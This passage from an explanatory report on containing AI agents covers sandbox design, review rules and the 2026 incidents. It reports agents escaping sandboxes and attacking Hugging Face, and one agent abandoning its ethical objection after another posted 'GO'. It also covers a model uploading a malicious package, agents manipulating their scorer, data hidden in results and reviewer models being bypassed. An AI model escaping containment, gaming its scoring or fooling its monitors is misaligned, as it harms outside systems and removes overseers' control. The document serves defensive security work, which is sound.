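| The agent ruins its copy of the project | None | 1 night of fixes | £60 | 1 night | The developer |

The agent can complete only the last three by itself, and they are within the company's limit. The first two would be as damaging as before, but now they can happen only if a person also makes a mistake. The University of Cambridge notes in its guidance on Docker Sandboxes that isolating an agent from the host doesn't show that its code is correct or safe to release.

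Passing the tests doesn't show that either. Winninger hid 11 backdoors in a Python program of about 500 lines, and the program still passed its tests. A small language model then reviewed the program one function at a time. It found six backdoors in the ordinary version, and ten in a version with strict data types and written rules beside the code, when it also had extracts from the documentation. In every version it missed a backdoor that silently skipped any record with a certain flag. In booking software, a change like that could make some patients' appointments disappear.

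The experiment is small, and the way the model reviewed the code mattered a great deal. In an earlier trial with eight backdoors, the model looked at each function only once. It found five in the ordinary version and four in the stricter one with documentation. An automatic reviewer is therefore worth adding, but the company shouldn't rely on it to replace a person. Its review rules are:

```
reviewers:       2, neither of whom assigned the fault
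size:            at most 300 changed lines
build scripts:   read every changed line before running anything
testing:         in a new microVM without real credentials
release:         one clinic for 2 days, then the rest
```

The first clinic has 300 patients. If the new version's database account can read only that clinic's records, a harmful change exposes 0.5% of all patients during those two days. A backdoor that stays inactive until the third day would get past this check, so the reviewers still have to look for code that behaves differently on certain dates or for certain customers.

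The provider poses a different kind of risk because the agent has to send it code to do the job, and a later review can't prevent that. The manager has to decide before the first run whether the provider's terms for storing and using the code are acceptable.

### A non-technical user on a laptop

Now suppose the user is the company's bookkeeper, who wants an agent to match invoices with payments. She can't judge a shell command or review code, so the design can't depend on her doing either. These settings change:

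```
machine:           fixed microVM, set up by an administrator
files:             a copy of the folder she chooses
originals:         read-only
results:           a new folder, as plain values without macros
packages:          already installed
network:           the model gateway only
email and bank:    not connected
exceptions:        none
before replacing:  show the number and names of the files
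stop:              one button, which freezes the microVM
```

Macros are small programs inside a spreadsheet. If the agent could save one, the macro might run outside the sandbox when the user opened the file, much like a planted build script.

Without a connection to the bank, the agent can't pay a false invoice. It can still match payments to the wrong customers, and the bookkeeper has to catch those errors. She can compare the totals with the bank statement and check a sample of the matches.

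If the administrator's laptop can't run a microVM, she can use a hosted one. Anthropic offers Claude Code cloud sessions, in virtual machines it manages, for people on a device with no local setup. A hosted machine keeps the agent away from the rest of the laptop, but the provider then stores the invoices as well as reading them. The agent also shouldn't get the default list of allowed websites, because she needs none of those sites.

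### A laboratory testing a model's hacking ability

The second change replaces the company with a laboratory that is testing how well a model can attack computer systems and has switched off the safeguards that make it refuse. The company's design assumed that the agent might attack its sandbox, but the laboratory should expect an attempt in any run, and a more skilful one.

```
machines:           separate hardware, used for nothing else
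runs at once:       one per physical machine
targets:            simulated systems inside the test network
internet:           no physical connection
model service:      dedicated, inside the isolated network
packages and tools: on a read-only disk, checked beforehand
credentials:        fake ones that work only on the targets
exceptions:         none during a run
monitoring:         automatic, with a person on duty
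stop when:          anything outside the target list receives traffic
to stop:            cut the network and power from outside
afterwards:         inspect the results, then erase the machines
```

The model has to run inside the isolated network, because a connection to an outside provider would be a route out. The laboratory also does without the company's gateway and shared download program. Both are reasonable for fixing booking software, but a skilled attacker might find a flaw in either.

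*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports a similar view among security experts after the OpenAI incident. They say that models with the strongest hacking abilities may need completely isolated test environments, because ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened internet controls, added monitoring during runs and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations.

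The laboratory can make the isolated test more realistic by putting saved web pages and common hacking tools on the disk. If a model fails because it lacks a tool, the staff can add that tool and repeat the test without connecting the network to the internet.

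## Whether a sandbox can hold a highly capable model

The incidents of 2026 started a dispute about whether any sandbox can contain a model that is good at finding software flaws. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptography professor at Johns Hopkins University, weighs the arguments of two camps. Information security specialists say that the AI companies built poor infrastructure and that competent engineers know how to make sandboxes that work. Alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as their developers intend, say that a sufficiently intelligent agent will get past any sandbox, so the only lasting solution is a model that won't try to get out.

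Green has sympathy for both camps, but thinks both overlook agents that do harm without leaving their sandboxes.

### What an escape from a weak sandbox shows

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls the escape through OpenAI's shared package service a classic isolation failure. Horatau contrasts this design with web browsers, whose designers add further defences because they assume hostile code will eventually take over the sandbox. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, thinks even an open model from 2025 could have escaped this way with a suitable harness.

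The human response was also poor. OpenAI reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and found that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Eleven days later, the agents began the activity that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

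If the sandbox was this weak, its failure is little evidence about whether better ones would work. Suppose a weak sandbox fails 99% of the time if strong sandboxes work, and 100% of the time if no sandbox does. An escape is then almost equally likely either way, so it gives hardly any reason to favor one possibility over the other. Green agrees with the security specialists on this point. As long as the companies contain their agents badly, outsiders can't tell whether escapes are due to the models or the infrastructure.

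Tests of stronger boundaries are more informative. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits on an experiment with GPT 5.6-Cyber. The model succeeded often enough to convince the company that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Even a virtual display adds code for the agent to attack. In October, OpenAI reported that its own red-teaming agents, told to attack its defences, had found escapes from hardened virtual machines. These results are good evidence against relying on a single virtual machine, but much weaker evidence against a design with several boundaries and no route to the internet.

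Good practice may also be hard to keep up. According to Green, OpenAI effectively had no security team with clear authority over training and evaluation runs, or the power to overrule researchers who wanted fewer restrictions. Green also quotes an anonymous engineer from OpenAI's agent security team, who says that thousands of researchers keep changing the environments. Each change can undermine an assumption made when securing them. The security specialists may be right that known methods would have contained the agents, but a company still has to apply them correctly every day.

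### Unknown flaws and useful openings

The alignment camp can point out that OpenAI's agents discovered unknown flaws in widely used software, and an operator can't patch an unknown flaw. But exploiting a flaw gives the agent only the flawed program's access. If OpenAI's package service had been unable to reach the internet or other internal systems, an agent that took it over would have controlled little more than a collection of packages.

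Green's second argument is that a sandbox has to leave openings, because agents need information to be useful, such as from the internet, a database or a tool. Green compares this to a prison with impregnable walls whose front gate stands open all day for visitors and packages. The walls still force everything through the gate, but the guards have to inspect all of it.

People can't inspect what agents send out of a sandbox, because agents produce too much data and can disguise it. Another model has to do the inspection, usually one that is cheaper and less capable than the agent. Green concludes that such a sandbox poses another version of the alignment problem, since the operator has to trust the inspecting model.

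The investigation at OpenAI supports the point about volume. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe it deceived them, but they can't confirm this. Green adds that GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped review the transcripts, often uncritically took on the viewpoint of the agent under review.

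The argument is much weaker for narrow openings. If an agent can return only a form with ten yes-or-no answers, a short program can reject anything else, and each form carries at most ten bits. The operator needs a clever guard only when the agent must send out something a simple program can't check, such as an essay or a code change.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three researchers, told Sabin that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. Cotra also said the agents kept cooperating after they had found the answers, and began studying and manipulating the system that scored them. Giving agents solvable tasks might therefore not have removed their whole motive. This is a good reason to work on models' motives too, but a sandbox is still needed for the cases where that work fails.

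### Whether defenders can find the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws. OpenAI said in August that it expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. In *Everything is about to "go dark"*, Green (2026) worries that AI will make software so secure that police and intelligence agencies can no longer hack into phones. Developers have decades of old flaws to fix, but Green says they are making progress and are starting to scan new code before any person handles it.

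Defenders have the advantage of searching for flaws before the agent runs, with full access to the source code and settings. But they have to find nearly every flaw, while the agent may need only one. Suppose a sandbox and its supporting services contain 40 exploitable flaws, and a search has an independent 95% chance of finding each one. The search finds all 40 only about 13% of the time (0.95^40). With three flaws, it finds them all about 86% of the time. Removing unnecessary software, such as the virtual display, can therefore help more than searching harder.

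A flaw can also stay open long after it is found. Some sandbox products have taken more than a year to adopt a published fix, and a strong agent could use the flaw throughout that time. A company training a new model also faces the risk that it may find flaws the current one misses. In its August account of the incident, OpenAI accepts that safeguards have to stay ahead of the risks, and that it may have to slow the growth of its models' capabilities to achieve this.

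### Three layers and a shared weakness

Both camps can agree that any single boundary may fail. The value of adding more depends on whether they fail together. Suppose a sandbox has three layers, and each has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can find and use. If the layers are independent, a flaw in one makes a flaw in another no more likely, and the chance that all three fail is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

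That is one chance in 8,000. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a shared weakness that defeats all three layers at once, such as one administrator password for all of them. The chance of total failure becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1%

The shared weakness makes an escape about 81 times as likely. The figures are invented, but they show which improvements matter:

| Design | Chance that every layer fails |
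|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.0125% |
| Three layers with a 1% shared weakness | 1.01% |
| A fourth layer with the same shared weakness | 1.00% |
| Three layers with the shared weakness cut to 0.5% | 0.51% |
| Three independent layers, each with a 30% chance of failing | 2.7% |

Adding the fourth layer barely reduces the risk, while halving the shared weakness nearly halves it. The last row illustrates Cotra's warning by pitting a stronger model against the same software. The layers are still independent, but the new model is better at attacking all of them, so an escape is 216 times as likely as before.

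OpenAI's technical report argues that agents would have to get past all of a system's independent controls at once. That is true only if the operator repairs each breach quickly. Agents at OpenAI left notes and credentials that later runs could use, so a group of agents could defeat one control this week and another the next. If the operator detects the first breach, closes it and erases what the agents left behind, the agents have to start again.

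### Making layers independent

Two layers that run the same code can fail because of the same flaw. A container inside another container adds little protection against a flaw in the kernel they share. A microVM and a separate physical firewall have much less in common, so a single flaw is less likely to defeat both.

Layers can also depend on the same people and permissions. If one cloud account can change both the virtual machines and the firewall, an agent that steals the account's credential can get through both. One mistake in an automated setup script can misconfigure every layer the script installs.

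An operator can look for these connections by listing each layer's software, hardware, administrators, credentials, setup scripts and permitted destinations. Any entry on two lists is a possible shared weakness. The package service at OpenAI would have appeared on more than one list as a permitted destination. The operator can then test each layer separately by giving a test agent full control of the layer inside it.

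Using two different products for independence takes money and effort, because both need updates and staff who understand them. A company that can't maintain the second product properly may be better off with one. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* suggests applying familiar measures more thoroughly: narrower credentials, faster repairs, more monitoring and no untrusted programs on a shared kernel.

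### Harm in output that the sandbox permits

Even perfect layers wouldn't prevent harm from the work the agent is supposed to deliver. Suppose the web shop asks its agent to write code that lets customers download their invoices. If the code checks only that a customer has logged in, and not that the invoice belongs to them, anyone with an account can download everybody's invoices.

Both versions are a few lines in a file the agent is allowed to change. They use the same memory and make no network connections, so no rule about files, networks or computing power can block one and allow the other. The damage starts after a colleague accepts the change and publishes it, perhaps weeks after the shop deleted the sandbox. The same applies to a wrong figure in a financial report or bad advice in an email.

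Sometimes a simple program can check an agent's output completely, for example by confirming that a list is in order or that matched payments add up to the bank balance. The operator then doesn't have to trust the agent on that point. No such program can confirm that a large code change is harmless, so people have to review it. Winninger's hidden backdoors passed the software's ordinary tests.

An agent can also misuse a system it is allowed to contact. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, says the agents in the AISI incident could do more than they were meant to. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of a gym's booking agent whose permissions specified which part of the booking system it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. The booking system has to enforce the limit on reservations, because the network connection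 is the same for every customer.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection of Python software, during a hacking test. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the model did have access. According to Willison, 15 real systems ran the package before PyPI's scanners got it removed about an hour later. The model didn't have to break into those systems, because other people's software downloaded and ran the file.

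### Agents that obey the wrong person

Green's third argument is that today's models cause trouble mainly because they follow orders too readily. At OpenAI, an agent that had judged an attack on Hugging Face "clearly unethical" changed its mind after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Green worries that this obedience could make a worm possible, a hostile message that spreads from one agent to the next. Each agent would follow the message's instructions and pass them on by email or in a shared document, without leaving its sandbox. OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on such messages, though by the end of September Green had not seen a case outside tests.

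Green's example of a possible victim is Muse, Meta's personal agent, which Green considers well designed. It runs in a container and can't read its user's credentials, and programs outside the sandbox check its actions. But some of those programs have to classify messages as legitimate or not, and Green compares that task to spam filtering, which defenders have been losing at for thirty years.

A sandbox can still slow a worm by limiting whom each agent can contact. Suppose every hijacked agent writes to 20 others, and 10% of them obey. Each agent then hijacks two more on average, and the tenth round of messages hijacks about 1,000 agents. If the sandbox allows only five contacts, each agent hijacks an average of 0.5 others, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about two agents in total. The limit is easy to apply to a coding agent but difficult for a personal assistant, whose job is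 to write to people.

### What monitoring and model training add

Monitoring can catch harmful behaviour that a fixed rule permits. OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

Using a model as the monitor can make things worse. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got harmful code past the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode, in 80% of attempts by Rehberger's account. In a few runs, the agent detected the problem and tried to stop the harmful program, but the reviewer blocked it from doing so. Rehberger still recommends a sandbox for unattended agents.

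Training affects how often an agent tries to get out of its sandbox. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for exploring their environment in unintended ways when a task's normal tools didn't work. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs for the model that led the intrusion. The company now tries to detect and discourage it during training.

Instructions can help too. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running the hacking test with the harness and instructions from its Codex product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their previous rate. That is a large improvement from a change that takes little effort, but it only shows how the model usually behaves, so it can't rule out that the model could still carry out such attacks.

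Anthropic divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the chance, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access. A sandbox limits the damage directly. These protections aren't fully independent, because the same misleading text may fool both the agent and its monitor if they run on similar models.

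### Physical disconnection

The strongest boundary is an air gap, in which no cable or radio link connects the agent's computers to any other network. Without a connection, there is no firewall whose flaws the agent could exploit to send data out. OpenAI's offline training environment is not fully air-gapped, because it keeps some connections for running the system.

An air gap has high costs:

- The model has to run inside it, so the operator needs suitable hardware and a copy of the model. Customers of a hosted model don't have that copy.
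- Staff have to carry in data, software and security updates by hand, and they can't monitor or repair the system from home.
- The tests become less realistic. Green points out that evaluations work best when the agent isn't sure that it is in one, and a sealed environment makes this obvious.
- An agent that answers customers or repairs a live website can't do its job.

Some channels remain even then, and removable drives are the best known. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, could spread on USB drives and damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site with no internet connection. Computers also give off heat, sound and radio signals that a nearby device might pick up, though the recipient has to know what to look for. Separate rooms, shielding and a ban on phones make these signals harder to pick up.

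The operator can carry drives in but never out, and destroy them after use. But people still need the results, and an agent can hide information in them. If the agent can choose which tasks to fail, a pass-or-fail table for 700 tasks can carry up to 700 bits, enough for two 256-bit keys. Publishing only the total score would reduce this to fewer than ten bits. An agent may also try to persuade the staff who read its messages to connect something, so nobody should be able to do that alone.

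A laboratory that wants to measure hacking ability can accept these restrictions, because it may need only a score. But a company that uses an agent to write software has to take the software out of the air-gapped environment, along with any flaws the agent put in it.
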